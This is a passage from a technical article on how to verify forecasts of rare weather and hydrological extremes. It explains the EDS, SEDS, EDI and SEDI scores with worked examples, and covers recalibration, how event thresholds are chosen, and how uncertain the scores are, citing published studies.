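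A more serious weakness is that the EDS formula does not include false alarms. A forecaster who always predicts the event never misses it, so a/n equals p and the score is 2 − 1 = 1, the perfect value. Finley's table gives an EDS of 0.74, and he could have raised it to 1 by forecasting a tornado on all 2,803 occasions. Stephenson and colleagues advised reporting the frequency bias alongside the score. Ferro and Stephenson went further, saying that nobody should calculate the EDS for rare events without first recalibrating the forecasts. The EDS therefore cannot be used on forecasts like Finley's, which were only yes or no and have no underlying number to recalibrate.

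### The symmetric version

The next attempt came from researchers who studied clouds. Hogan, O'Connor and Illingworth (2009), in *Verification of cloud-fraction forecasts*, used radar and lidar at sites in Europe to check how much of each box in a weather model's grid contained cloud. About 80% of the time the answer was none, and with so many tied values they could not recalibrate in the usual way. They therefore changed the score, which they named the symmetric extreme dependency score (SEDS):

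SEDS = (ln q + ln p) / ln(a/n) − 1, where q = (a + b)/n

The new term, q, is the share of cases in which the forecaster predicts the event. The score is called symmetric because swapping misses and false alarms leaves it unchanged. Always forecasting the event gives a perfect EDS, but it makes q equal to 1 and the SEDS zero. Finley's own forecasts have a SEDS of 0.59. After recalibration, q equals p, and the SEDS and EDS are identical.

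For raw forecasts, the SEDS has the same limit as the EDS only if the frequency bias settles at a positive constant, which it doesn't always do. *PARDIG* (2026), which estimates rainfall from satellite data, compares its results with two weather-model products, ERA5 and HRES. The frequency bias of both products drops rapidly towards zero above 5 mm an hour, so they predict hardly any of the heaviest rain. When the bias changes like this, the SEDS for ever rarer events reflects that change as well as the link between forecasts and observations.

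The SEDS also needs a lot of data. Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010), in *Equitability revisited*, calculated the average score of random forecasts with 1,000 cases and a base rate of 2%. It should be zero but is about −0.5, because random forecasts average only 0.4 hits in such a sample and usually have none, which lowers the score to −1. The average comes within 0.01 of zero only with more than 25,000 cases. The ETS is not strictly equitable either, despite its name, but about 30 cases are enough for that score.

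In *Verification of extreme events in numerical weather prediction* (2014), Thomas Haiden of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts recommends a practical compromise of calculating scores for events that happen once or twice a year and studying the most extreme ones case by case.

### A higher threshold or a quieter year

The base rate can fall because someone raises the threshold, say from a 3-metre flood to a 5-metre one, or because a year happens to have few floods above the same 3-metre threshold. A score is degenerate if it tends to a trivial value as the threshold rises. It is base-rate dependent if it can change in a year with few floods even though the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same.

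Ferro and Stephenson illustrate the second case with two invented periods of 1,000 forecasts each. The forecasting system is the same in both, but the event is three times as common in the second. The CSI and Peirce scores below are calculated from their counts.

| Base rate | H | F | Peirce | CSI | EDS | SEDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

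The CSI suggests that the forecasts improved, while the EDS suggests that they became much worse. Only the Peirce score stays the same, because it depends only on H and F. Ferro and Stephenson call such a score base-rate independent, and they value this property because forecasters can't control how many events occur.

The same problem arises in medicine, where the base rate is the prevalence of a disease. Mbizvo and Larner (2024), in *On the Dependence of the Critical Success Index (CSI) on Prevalence*, used results from 755 patients who took a short cognitive test, which flagged 91% of those with dementia and 29% of the others. If those rates stay fixed, the CSI is 0.705 in a clinic where half the patients have dementia and 0.251 in one where a tenth do. The Peirce score is 0.62 in both. Mason had published a study of the same question for weather forecasts in 1989, though Mbizvo and Larner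 believed that theirs was the first.

The two properties are separate, and scores exist with every combination of them:

| | Degenerate | Not degenerate |
|---|---|---|
| **Base-rate dependent** | CSI, ETS | EDS, SEDS |
| **Base-rate independent** | hit rate, Peirce score, odds ratio | SEDI |

The Peirce score does not change when only the number of floods changes, but for recalibrated forecasts it falls towards zero as the threshold rises, because the hit rate falls. Baggio and Muzy chose it as their main yes/no score partly because it has no explicit dependence on the base rate. This makes it a good choice for comparing a dry year with a wet one, but its values for 50 mm and 5 mm of rain are still not comparable.

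Dependence on the base rate does not explain why scores fall to zero as events become rarer. Scores calculated only from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F do not depend on the base rate, yet one of them, H − F, still falls to zero. Even specialists conflate the two problems. Hogan and colleagues described the tendency of scores to reach a meaningless limit as an "intrinsic dependence" on the base rate, and *PARDIG* calls it "base-rate degeneracy".

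Subtracting chance hits does not prevent this fall either, because when events are very rare there are almost none to subtract. At a base rate of 0.1% in the worked example, chance accounts for 0.1 of the 25 hits, and the ETS and the CSI are both 0.14. *A Dual-TransUNet Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Source Precipitation Merging* (2026) nonetheless recommends the ETS as particularly suitable for rare, high-impact rainfall because it removes chance hits. *DPSformer* (2025), which presents a heavy-rain forecasting model, reports the ETS and the CSI alongside SEDI.

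## How is the Symmetric Extremal Dependence Index calculated, and what does its value mean?

The Symmetric Extremal Dependence Index (SEDI) depends on only two numbers from the contingency table, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. Ferro and Stephenson designed it to fix two faults of the extreme dependency score (EDS), which does not account for false alarms and changes with the base rate. They did this in two steps, starting with a simpler score, the extremal dependence index (EDI).

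### From EDS to SEDI

Hits make up a share Hp of all cases, where p is the base rate, so the formula for the EDS simplifies to:

EDS = (ln p − ln H) / (ln p + ln H)

Ferro and Stephenson wanted to remove p, and found a replacement in F. Recalibrated forecasts have as many false alarms as misses, which means that

F = p(1 − H) / (1 − p)

For very rare events, p and H are usually both close to zero, so F is close to p. Putting F in place of p gives the EDI:

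EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H)

For recalibrated forecasts, the EDI has the same limit as the EDS as events become rarer. Unlike the EDS, it falls when false alarms increase.

The EDI still depends on which outcome counts as the event. Suppose a table records forecasts of wind above 10 metres a second. Someone who needs calm weather could use the same table to score forecasts of wind at or below that speed. The hit rate would then be 1 − F and the false-alarm rate 1 − H, and the EDI would usually change. Ferro and Stephenson prevented this by adding terms in 1 − F and 1 − H:

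SEDI = [ln F + ln(1 − H) − ln H − ln(1 − F)] / [ln F + ln(1 − H) + ln H + ln(1 − F)]

As F and H approach zero, the logarithms of 1 − F and 1 − H also approach zero, so SEDI has the same limit as the EDI.

The numerator is minus the logarithm of the odds ratio, H(1 − F) / [F(1 − H)]. The odds ratio has no upper limit, but dividing by the denominator scales its logarithm to between −1 and 1.

Grouping the terms in pairs makes the formula easier to read. Pick one event and one non-event at random. The chance that the forecaster was right about both is R = H(1 − F), and the chance of being wrong about both is W = F(1 − H). Then

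SEDI = (ln W − ln R) / (ln W + ln R)

This is the EDI formula with R in place of H and W in place of F.

### A worked example

Ferro and Stephenson's invented forecasts, which have a base rate of 10%, produce this table:

| | Event happened | Event did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Event forecast** | 55 | 45 |
| **Event not forecast** | 45 | 855 |

H is 55/100, or 0.55, and F is 45/900, or 0.05. R is therefore 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.5225, and W is 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225. Their logarithms are −0.649 and −3.794, so

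SEDI = (−3.794 + 0.649) / (−3.794 − 0.649) = −3.145 / −4.443 = 0.71

The odds ratio is 55 × 855 / (45 × 45), or 23.2, and its logarithm is 3.145, as expected. The EDI for the same table is 0.67 and the EDS is 0.59.

In their wetter period, 300 of the 1,000 cases are events. The same forecasting system has 165 hits, 35 false alarms, 135 misses and 665 correct negatives. H is still 0.55 and F is still 0.05, so SEDI stays at 0.71, while the EDS drops to 0.34.

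Ferro and Stephenson justify this property, base-rate independence, by treating the events and the non-events as two separate samples. A larger sample of events gives a better estimate of the hit rate, the share of events that the forecaster catches, but should not systematically change it. This assumes that the extra events are of the same kind. If a wet year brings large winter storms instead of summer thunderstorms, the hit rate may rise because the storms are easier to forecast, and SEDI will rise with it. With a base-rate-dependent score such as the EDS, we could not tell whether a change came from the forecasts or just from the number of storms.

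### What happens as events become rarer

The earlier example of recalibrated forecasts whose share of hits is p^1.2 shows how SEDI behaves as the threshold rises:

| Base rate | H | F | Log of odds ratio | EDS | EDI | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.041 | 3.69 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.0061 | 4.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.00075 | 6.10 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

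The critical success index falls from 0.46 to 0.14 over the same range. SEDI settles towards 0.67, because the top and bottom of the fraction grow at rates that keep their ratio steady. In 1900, the statistician G. U. Yule proposed an older way of fitting the odds ratio into the range from −1 to 1, which divides the odds ratio minus 1 by the odds ratio plus 1. This score instead approaches 1 whenever the odds ratio keeps growing, however many events the forecasts miss. In this example it gives 0.95, 0.98 and 0.996.

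At most rainfall thresholds at Eskdalemuir, the SEDI was higher than the EDI, which was higher than the EDS. All three converged on about two-thirds for the heaviest rain.

The approach from above matters when reading a graph of SEDI. In *Verification of extreme weather events*, Magnusson, Haiden and Richardson (2014) scored the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' four-day forecasts of wind, rain and temperature in Europe. SEDI fell as they raised the threshold, and faster above the 95th percentile. They concluded that the 95th percentile was still within the system's "comfort zone" and that skill fell considerably beyond it.

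Part of that pattern would appear even if the link between forecasts and observations were equally strong at every threshold. In the p^1.2 example, SEDI is 0.82 at the 80th percentile, 0.76 at the 95th and 0.73 at the 98th. It falls by about 0.004 per percentile point between the 80th and 95th percentiles, and by about 0.009 between the 95th and 98th, because that last step makes the event two and a half times rarer. The hit rate also falls, so forecasters do catch a smaller share of the rarer events. But a steeper decline near the 100th percentile does not by itself show that a model has reached the limit of its skill.

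SEDI may also help when the size of the forecast area changes. Hitchens and Brooks (2014), in *Evaluation of SPC Outlooks using the Symmetric Extremal Dependency Index*, applied it to severe-weather outlooks in the United States and found that it varied less across spatial scales than other common measures. That would make sense if the event is rarer in smaller areas, since each is less likely to contain a storm on any given day.

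### What 1, 0 and negative values mean

SEDI is zero when H equals F. In a large sample, random forecasts score zero however often they predict the event. A positive value means the forecasts are better than chance, and a negative value means they are worse. Reversing every forecast flips the sign of SEDI, so forecasts that score −0.71 are as informative as forecasts that score 0.71 if the user knows to reverse them.

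A value near 1 is harder to interpret. SEDI approaches 1 even if only one kind of error becomes very rare, although Ferro and Stephenson write that it does so only as H approaches 1 and F approaches 0. If the hit rate stays at 0.1 while the false-alarm rate shrinks towards zero, ln F dominates the top and bottom of the fraction, and the ratio tends to 1. It does so slowly, but the effect is large enough to matter in practice.

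*Multi-Quantile Regression for Extreme Precipitation Downscaling* (Najafi, Lagerwall and colleagues, 2026) uses SEDI as its main score for extreme rain. The paper's neural network turns coarse weather data into detailed daily rainfall maps, and each grid square on each day counts as one case. An older model, used for comparison, caught only 54 of the 537 California cases with more than 200 mm of rain. Its SEDI was 0.705, almost the same as that of Ferro and Stephenson's hypothetical forecaster, who catches 55% of events. The older model scored this high despite its 10% hit rate because its false-alarm rate was tiny. With 102 million cases in the test, a SEDI of 0.705 implies only about 200 false alarms, or two for every million non-events.

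Both sets of forecasts are far better than chance, but a SEDI of 0.7 doesn't mean that forecasters caught 70% of the events. Nor do equal steps in SEDI correspond to equal numbers of extra hits. For recalibrated forecasts of 100 events in 1,000 cases, the values are:

| Events caught, out of 100 | F | SEDI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (chance) | 0.100 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 0.083 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.056 | 0.65 |
| 75 | 0.028 | 0.88 |
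| 90 | 0.011 | 0.97 |

An extra hit raises the SEDI less when a forecaster already has many hits. Catching 50 events instead of 25 adds 0.34 to the score, while going from 50 to 75 adds 0.23. One more hit adds 0.025 for a forecaster with 10 hits and about 0.0025 for one with 98. In numerical experiments, Ferro and Stephenson found the EDI and SEDI more non-linear than the symmetric extreme dependency score (SEDS). They had expected some non-linearity, because a score must transform the counts non-linearly to avoid degenerating. This non-linearity means that differences between high scores can look smaller than they are.

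### Curves of hit rate against false-alarm rate

Warning more readily usually raises both H and F. The relative operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots H against F for every possible warning level. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the forecaster never warns, to the top right, where the forecaster always warns. Forecasts no better than chance lie on the diagonal between those corners, and better ones lie above it.

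Ferro and Stephenson use the ROC curve to separate how well a forecasting system could perform from how well it performs at one warning level. If a score has the same value at every point on the curve, the curve is one of the score's contours, or lines of constant value. Changing the warning level then doesn't change the score, so the score describes the whole system.

The contours of the EDS are horizontal lines, because it ignores false alarms, so they cannot match a real ROC curve. Those of the EDI and SEDI run from corner to corner as real curves do. For a constant value k, they satisfy:

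EDI: H = F^((1 − k)/(1 + k))

SEDI: [F(1 − H)]^(1 − k) = [H(1 − F)]^(1 + k)

A SEDI contour is symmetric about the line from the top left corner to the bottom right, while an EDI contour leans to one side unless k = 0. The better-fitting shape depends on the forecasts. For rain above 17.5 mm at Eskdalemuir, Ferro and Stephenson found that a contour of constant odds ratio fitted poorly, lying too high near the bottom left and too low near the top right.

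The heavy-rain forecasts for Madagascar provide three points on a ROC curve, one for each level of risk at which a user might have issued a warning:

| Warn when the risk is at least | H | F | Frequency bias | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.70 | 0.21 | 1.38 | 0.65 |
| medium | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| high | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

If the ROC curve followed a SEDI contour, all three values would be 0.68, and the hit rates would be 0.74 at low risk and 0.46 at high risk. The actual hit rate is close to 0.74 at low risk but well below 0.46 at high risk. With only 50 wet days in the sample, some of the gap may be due to chance. Still, the score ranges from 0.49 to 0.68 even though the forecasters' knowledge of the weather doesn't change.

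### Why the forecasts need recalibrating

Ferro and Stephenson therefore recommend calculating SEDI only after recalibrating the forecasts. In Madagascar that would mean using the medium level, where warnings were almost as frequent as heavy rain.

Recalibration prevents one system from scoring better than another just because it issues warnings more often. It also makes the limit for rare events meaningful. F can replace the base rate in the formula because the two are nearly equal when misses equal false alarms. Without recalibration, a changing frequency bias can distort the limit, as it does for the SEDS.

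Magnusson and colleagues follow the advice by pooling the European stations for each threshold and three-month period, then shifting the percentile on the forecast side until misses equal false alarms. The mismatch they correct can be large. At Heathrow Airport in July, the hottest tenth of days at noon are above 26 °C in the observations but above only 23.5 °C in the forecasts. A forecast of 24 °C should therefore count as a forecast of an unusually hot day, even though an observed 24 °C would not be unusually hot.

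The correction uses observations from the period under test, so forecasters could not have known it exactly in advance. Magnusson and colleagues therefore interpret the result as "potential rather than actual skill". They also report the frequency bias, as Ferro and Stephenson advise, because it affects people who use the raw forecasts. A river model that always predicts water levels a metre too low could have an excellent recalibrated SEDI and still give no flood warnings.

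Recalibration also has a drawback, as Ferro and Stephenson's own numbers show. SEDI itself does not depend on the base rate, but matching warnings to events separately in each period can make the scores depend on it, because this moves the forecasts to a different point on the ROC curve. In a variant of their wetter period, the system issues 300 warnings instead of 200, to match the 300 events. It has 195 hits and 105 false alarms, so H is 0.65, F is 0.15, and SEDI falls from 0.71 to 0.66. SEDI would have stayed at 0.71 only if the ROC curve followed a line of constant SEDI, in which case the system would have caught 68% of the events.

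To compare a dry year with a wet one, it may be better to recalibrate once over the whole record and keep the threshold fixed. Magnusson and colleagues recalibrate every three months, so some of the variation in their scores over time could come from changes in the number of events.

### What happens when users skip this step

Many users calculate SEDI without recalibrating. Najafi and colleagues' results for Florida show how much this can affect a comparison. Their new model produces several rainfall estimates for each grid square, including one that actual rainfall should have only a 0.1% chance of exceeding. This deliberately high estimate identified 1,598 of 2,111 cases with more than 200 mm of rain in a day, for a SEDI of 0.932. The older model identified 88, for a SEDI of 0.564.

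The hit rates and SEDI values imply that, among 11.6 million cases, the new model's high estimate produced about 17,500 false alarms and the older model about 140. The new model therefore forecast such rain about nine times as often as it occurred, and the older one about a tenth as often. Some of the difference in SEDI may reflect better information about where heavy rain will fall, but the two models also differ greatly in how often they forecast it. Recalibrating both would separate the two effects.

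Najafi and colleagues report a SEDI of 0.564 for the older model and 0.405 for their own model's median estimate. They attribute the older model's higher score to its predicting too much rain overall.

Fixed thresholds raise the same difficulty. *YingLong-weather* (2024) compares an AI model with a physics-based one using wind-speed thresholds of 17.2 metres a second in one region and 10.8 in another. The AI model has a lower hit rate and a lower false-alarm ratio, but a higher SEDI overall. Frequency bias equals the hit rate divided by one minus the false-alarm ratio, so the AI model must have forecast strong winds less often than the physics-based model. It is unclear how the two would compare after recalibration.

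Other researchers choose the warning level that gives the highest SEDI. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Forecasting of Extreme Events through Dual-Stage Cascade Reservoir Computing*, did this for a neural network that predicts rare, intense bursts of light from a simulated laser. They chose the level on one part of the data and tested it on another. SEDI was 0.96 for alarms 10 nanoseconds ahead and 0.85 for alarms 20 nanoseconds ahead. This method is reasonable if the aim is a high SEDI, but it does not ensure that alarms are as frequent as bursts, so the scores are not comparable with those of a recalibrated system.

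Defining events by percentiles, as *FuXi-Extreme* (2023) does in testing an AI weather model, recalibrates the forecasts only if their threshold is a percentile of the forecasts themselves. If the 95th percentile of observed rain is the threshold for both forecasts and observations, a model that is too dry will still forecast too few events.

Reporting the frequency bias is useful even without recalibration. *PARDIG* reports it for its satellite rainfall estimates, whose bias over the United States and Japan stays between about 0.8 and 1.3 at rates up to 25 mm an hour. With a bias this close to 1, recalibration would probably change SEDI only modestly. Recalibration could matter more over Europe, where the bias declines above 7 mm an hour, though the bias there stays closer to 1 than that of the competing products.

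Finley's tornado forecasts have a SEDI of 0.75, but as plain yes-or-no forecasts they can't be recalibrated.

### Empty cells

SEDI is undefined if any cell of the contingency table is zero, because the formula then contains the logarithm of zero. This happens often with rare events, since a model may forecast all or none of a handful of floods.

Najafi and colleagues report a SEDI of 1.000 where their model caught all 15 cases of more than 300 mm in California, and 0.000 where models caught none of the 75 in Florida. SEDI does approach 1 as misses disappear. But a score of 0 would mean the forecasts were as good as chance, whereas SEDI approaches −1 when the hit rate falls to zero and some false alarms remain. Elsewhere, Najafi and colleagues give −0.210 to another version of the model that also had no hits.

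One remedy is to add a small number to every cell, but the score then depends on the number chosen. Suppose a forecaster misses all 100 events and raises 45 false alarms in the 900 cases without an event. Adding 0.5 to each cell gives a SEDI of −0.28, while adding 0.001 gives −0.59. Reporting the four counts avoids this problem.

The EDI can still be calculated when there are no misses, but it then equals 1 however many false alarms there are, unless the forecaster warns every time. For example, a town's flood warnings would get a perfect EDI if they came before every flood but also on half of all days without a flood.

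### What "symmetric" means, and how the scores handle common events

SEDI is "symmetric" because the score stays the same when the event is relabelled as the non-event and vice versa. In Ferro and Stephenson's table with 55 hits, this swap gives 855 hits, 45 false alarms, 45 misses and 55 correct negatives. SEDI is 0.71 for both tables, while the EDI rises from 0.67 to 0.88.

The SEDS is called symmetric for a different reason, which is that its value stays the same when the counts of false alarms and misses are exchanged. SEDI lacks this symmetry. In the wetter period with 35 false alarms and 135 misses, exchanging the two counts raises SEDI from 0.71 to 0.81.

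Each SEDI calculation covers one event, so a hydrologist interested in both floods and droughts needs two thresholds and two tables. "Symmetric" does not mean that SEDI scores both tails, such as very high and very low water levels. This is easy to confuse because *Uncovering Insights of Compound Flooding with Data-Driven AI* (2025) uses the name SEDI for a different formula that does combine the two tails.

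Ferro and Stephenson did not think symmetry was always desirable. If a system's ROC curve is asymmetric, the EDI may summarise it better than the SEDI. They recommended both scores over the EDS and SEDS.

A test on wind forecasts suggests that the EDI can also be useful for events that are not rare. In *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)*, Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026), from Croatia's weather service, compared yes/no scores across the whole range of event frequencies. They used theoretical contingency tables and operational forecasts of wind speed and direction from two similar versions of a model, in both strong and weak winds. Several common scores depended heavily on how often the event occurred. To their surprise, the EDI gave a consistent assessment for both rare and frequent events, though it still had some of the known limits of yes/no scores.

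The EDI depends only on H and F at any base rate, and it always ranges from −1 to 1. The range of the EDS, by contrast, shrinks when events are common. For recalibrated forecasts of an event that happens three-quarters of the time, the EDS cannot fall below −0.17. The EDI is not symmetric, however, so its value for strong winds is not directly comparable with its value for weak winds, even when both come from the same table.

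## How is the line between extreme and normal drawn, and how many events are enough?

Forecasters must choose a threshold that separates events from non-events before they can calculate SEDI or any other score from a contingency table. A high threshold picks out the floods and storms that do serious damage, but it leaves fewer events to count, so the score becomes less certain.

### Fixed amounts and local quantiles

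Fixed thresholds suit users whose losses depend on a physical amount, since a river above 4 metres will spill over a 4-metre levee no matter how often it reaches that level. With quantile thresholds, the amount that counts as extreme varies from place to place.

*FuXi-Extreme* uses both fixed and local thresholds to test its AI weather model. For the critical success index (CSI), it applies the same thresholds worldwide, from 2.5 to 70 mm of rain in six hours. These are China's thresholds for grading 24-hour rainfall, divided by four. The six-hour events are more common than the 24-hour ones, because a day with 100 mm must include at least one six-hour period with 25 mm or more, but a day with only 25 mm can include one too. For SEDI, the paper uses local percentiles, because 5 mm in six hours would be extreme in the Sahara but not at Big Bog in Hawaii, one of the rainiest places on Earth.

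A fixed threshold can also reward forecasters for knowing which places are wetter. Suppose a test combines 100 days from a wet place, where the event happened 40 times, with 100 days from a dry place, where it happened twice. A forecaster who predicts the event every day in the wet place and never in the dry one gets 40 hits, 60 false alarms, 2 misses and 98 correct negatives. The SEDI is 0.77, even though the forecasts don't distinguish event days from other days in either place. Using a local quantile as the threshold removes this advantage by making the event equally common in both places.

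Magnusson and colleagues chose local percentiles partly to allow this kind of comparison. When the severe storm Christian crossed the North Sea in October 2013, a fixed wind threshold of 16 metres a second marked events mainly over the sea, while the local 98th percentile also marked them on land. They add that the damage from a given wind depends on how often a place experiences it, because buildings and vegetation adapt.

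But weather can be locally rare and still harmless. Over most of Europe, the 98th percentile of wind speed in November is only 8–10 metres a second, a fresh breeze. *TailWeather* (Liu, Boy and Makkonen, 2026) labelled extreme weather over the world's land from 1981 to 2022, using ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Only about 3% of the days it flagged for exceeding the local 98th percentile of wind speed reached 20.8 metres a second, the start of force 9 on the Beaufort scale. ERA5 misses short gusts, so the true share may be higher.

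Liu and colleagues also compared their labels with EM-DAT, an international catalogue of disasters. Days hotter than roughly the local 99th percentile were about nine times more likely than average days to coincide with a recorded heat disaster, but fewer than 1% of those hot days, counted separately in each grid square, did. Sparse reporting in much of Africa and South America explains some of this low rate. The threshold that best matched the disaster records varied by hazard, from the 99th percentile for heat to the 70th percentile of wet days for heavy rain.

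### Return periods

Engineers often describe rarity by the return period, the average time between events. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any one year. If the climate is steady and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%.

A return period of T days corresponds to the 1 − 1/T quantile of daily values, so an event that happens on one day in 50 lies above the 98th percentile.

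| Event happens on average once in | Percentile of daily values | Event days in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 90th | 365 |
| 50 days | 98th | 73 |
| 1 year | 99.7th | 10 |
| 10 years | 99.97th | 1 |
| 100 years | 99.997th | 0.1 |

Magnusson and colleagues note that high-impact weather usually has a return period of more than ten years, so a decade of daily records from one station would contain about one such day, or none.

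The table counts days, but a flood can last for several. Anderson, Muñoz-Castro and colleagues (2025), in *What is a drought-to-flood transition?*, studied eight rivers and adjusted the threshold until each averaged two floods a year. That threshold was about the 99th percentile of daily flow, which a river exceeds on 3.65 days a year on average.

Daily averages can also hide a flood. Anderson and colleagues looked for a flood that the news media had reported on the Emme in Switzerland, but the average flow that day was only 17 cubic metres a second, which is not extreme for the river. The hourly record shows a peak of 255. The river rose and fell in less than 12 hours, so the daily average would not have exceeded any reasonable flood threshold.

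### What a percentile leaves open

The threshold for an event "above the 90th percentile" depends on which values are ranked. *FuXi-Extreme* takes its percentiles from 1993–2016 and tests its forecasts on 2018, so the share of events in 2018 can differ from 10%, and some places may have no events. If researchers take the 90th percentile from the test period instead, a tenth of the days will count as events even if the river never came near flooding. That threshold also can't be known until the test period is over.

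*FuXi-Extreme* calculates a separate threshold for each variable, month, time of day and grid point. For noon in April, for example, each grid point has about 720 values over the 24 years. About 72 of them lie above the 90th percentile, but fewer than four lie above the 99.5th, the highest threshold in the test, so one exceptional April could shift that threshold noticeably. Liu and colleagues instead use all days within 15 days of the date, over 30 years, which gives about 930 values and avoids a sudden change of threshold at the end of each month.

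Thresholds that vary by month and hour stop forecasters from scoring well just by knowing that July afternoons are hot. They also count an unusually mild January night as a "warm extreme". Such thresholds are a fair test of whether a model can predict unusual weather, but a threshold based on summer temperatures would be more useful to a health service planning for heatwaves.

The percentile used to define an event may not match its base rate. Liu and colleagues define heavy rain as anything above the 95th percentile of days with at least 1 mm, which is 1.2% of all days rather than 5%. Their heatwaves require three days in a row above the 90th percentile, which reduces the share from about 10% to 4.6%. Reporting the base rate alongside the percentile would prevent confusion.

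Another choice is whether to set the forecasts' threshold at the observed percentile or, as in recalibration, at the forecasts' own percentile. Forecasters can estimate the forecasts' percentile in advance from reforecasts, which are runs of the current model for past dates, but these may be few. For July temperatures at Heathrow Airport, Magnusson and colleagues had about 900 observations but only 288 reforecast values, of which about six would lie above the 98th percentile.

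The choice of reference period matters more when the climate is changing. With thresholds fixed to the climate of 1991–2020, Liu and colleagues found that the share of heatwave days rose from 3.7% in 1981–1990 to 5.9% in 2014–2023, while the share of cold-wave days fell from 6.4% to 3.1%. The CSI for heatwaves could improve over that time only because heatwaves became more common. SEDI does not depend directly on the base rate, but the fixed threshold now marks a less unusual event, which may be easier to forecast. Updating the reference period keeps the event equally rare, but a temperature that counted as extreme in 1985 might no longer count.

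A trend in river flow can also hide droughts. In a 17-year record of Italy's Savio River, Anderson and colleagues found most droughts in the early years. When they used a threshold that varied by day of the year, they found none during the severe drought reported in 2022. If the river's flow was changing over time, the dry early years would have lowered the threshold for the later ones.

### Drought thresholds

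A drought is a shortage that builds up over weeks or months, so a single dry day reveals little. One common measure is the Standardized Precipitation Index (SPI), which expresses how unusual a rainfall total is for the time of year. Liu and colleagues calculate it by adding up three months of rain and fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with no negative values, to the totals for the same months in 1991–2020. They allow separately for totals of exactly zero. The fitted distribution gives the probability G(x) of a total of x or less, which they convert to a position on the standard normal curve:

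SPI = Φ⁻¹(G(x))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A total with a 16% chance of being that low or lower has an SPI of about −1. Liu and colleagues use three cut-offs:

| SPI at or below | Share expected from the normal curve | Share found in 1991–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| −1.5 | 6.7% | 6.6% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 2.1% |

For any given month, the lowest cut-off is reached in about one year in 44, but the reference period is only 30 years long, so the cut-off's position depends heavily on how well the gamma distribution fits the driest years. The highest cut-off classes one month in six as drought, which is hardly rare.

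Hydrologists can standardise river flow in the same way, or use a low percentile of the flow as the drought threshold. Anderson and colleagues averaged the flow over the previous 30 days, required it to stay below the threshold for at least 30 days, and merged droughts less than 15 days apart. To get an average of one drought every two years, they had to set the threshold between about the 12th and 15th percentiles.

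Anderson and colleagues compared a single threshold for the whole record, separate thresholds for two halves of the year, and a threshold that changed daily. On the Ulvåa in Norway, only the daily threshold detected a reported drought that ended in a flood, because the low flow came outside the usual dry season. On the Ventura in California, the daily threshold broke up droughts or missed them because an empty riverbed is normal there in summer. Across the eight rivers, they detected only three of the reported sequences of drought and flood.

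Al-Yousuf, Han and Hannah (2026), in *Assessing the sensitivity of detection criteria for Drought-Flood Abrupt Alternation events*, tried 27 combinations of settings on 15 British river catchments. The number of switches from drought to flood they found depended most on the threshold, then on the longest gap allowed between the two, and comparatively little on the minimum length of a drought. They preferred a cut-off of −0.7 on a standardised index, which marks roughly the driest quarter of days.

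The minimum duration set for a drought can greatly affect a forecast's score. Suppose a river stays below the drought threshold for 31 days and the forecast puts it below for only 29 of them. Counting by day gives 29 hits and 2 misses. But if a drought must last at least 30 days, the forecast contains no drought and the whole event is a miss.

Studies often define floods and droughts differently, which makes the two hard to compare. Some count the highest flow of each year as a flood, even in a dry year, but define a drought as any flow below a threshold. *Finding Consistent Measurements For Drought And Flood Assessments*, an article from the Swedish disaster research centre CNDS, describes a method that uses thresholds for both. The method also measures how long each event lasts and the volume of surplus or missing water. The researchers used it to show that both extremes had worsened in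 Italy's Po basin.

### How uncertain is a SEDI value?

Suppose a test covers 211 days. The top 10% contains about 21 days and the top 1% about two. With two events, a recalibrated forecast can catch neither, one or both. Catching neither or both leaves an empty cell in the contingency table, so SEDI is undefined. Catching one gives a SEDI of 0.79. Since that is the only possible value, a good model and a poor one can get the same score.

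With more events, the standard error gives a rough idea of how much SEDI would vary from sample to sample. Ferro and Stephenson derive it by treating the m observed events as independent trials, each of which the forecaster either catches or misses. The hit rate H then has a standard error of √(H(1 − H)/m). Multiplying this by the rate at which SEDI changes with H gives, for recalibrated forecasts:

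standard error of SEDI = √(H(1 − H)/m) × 2 |A ln W + B ln R| / [H (ln W + ln R)²]

As before, R = H(1 − F) and W = F(1 − H), where F is the false-alarm rate. The other two terms are A = 1 + HF/[(1 − H)(1 − F)] and B = 2H/(1 − H).

In Ferro and Stephenson's invented example, H is 0.55, F is 0.05 and SEDI is 0.71. The part of the formula after the multiplication sign is then 1.04, so SEDI is about as uncertain as the hit rate. Adding and subtracting two standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval:

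| Events | Standard error of H | Standard error of SEDI | Approximate 95% interval for SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.48 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.63 to 0.78 |

The interval for 20 events is too wide to be very useful. At a base rate of 10%, it covers forecasters who catch anywhere from 36% to 84% of events.

Telling two models apart takes even more data. If researchers tested each model on a separate sample, they would need about 850 events per model before a difference of 0.05 in SEDI exceeded two standard errors. For events above the 98th percentile, that is 116 years of daily records at one station. Testing both models on the same days usually requires fewer events, because the models tend to miss the same ones, so much of the random variation in their scores cancels out.

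### Why 200 flood days can be worth only 20

Ferro and Stephenson's formula assumes that events are independent, but flood days come in runs. Suppose the 200 events are 20 floods of ten days each. If the forecaster catches or misses each flood as a whole, there are only 20 independent trials, and the standard error is 0.115 instead of 0.036.

Most cases fall somewhere in between. If each flood lasts k days and the outcomes on any two of its days have a correlation of ρ, then m flood days are worth about

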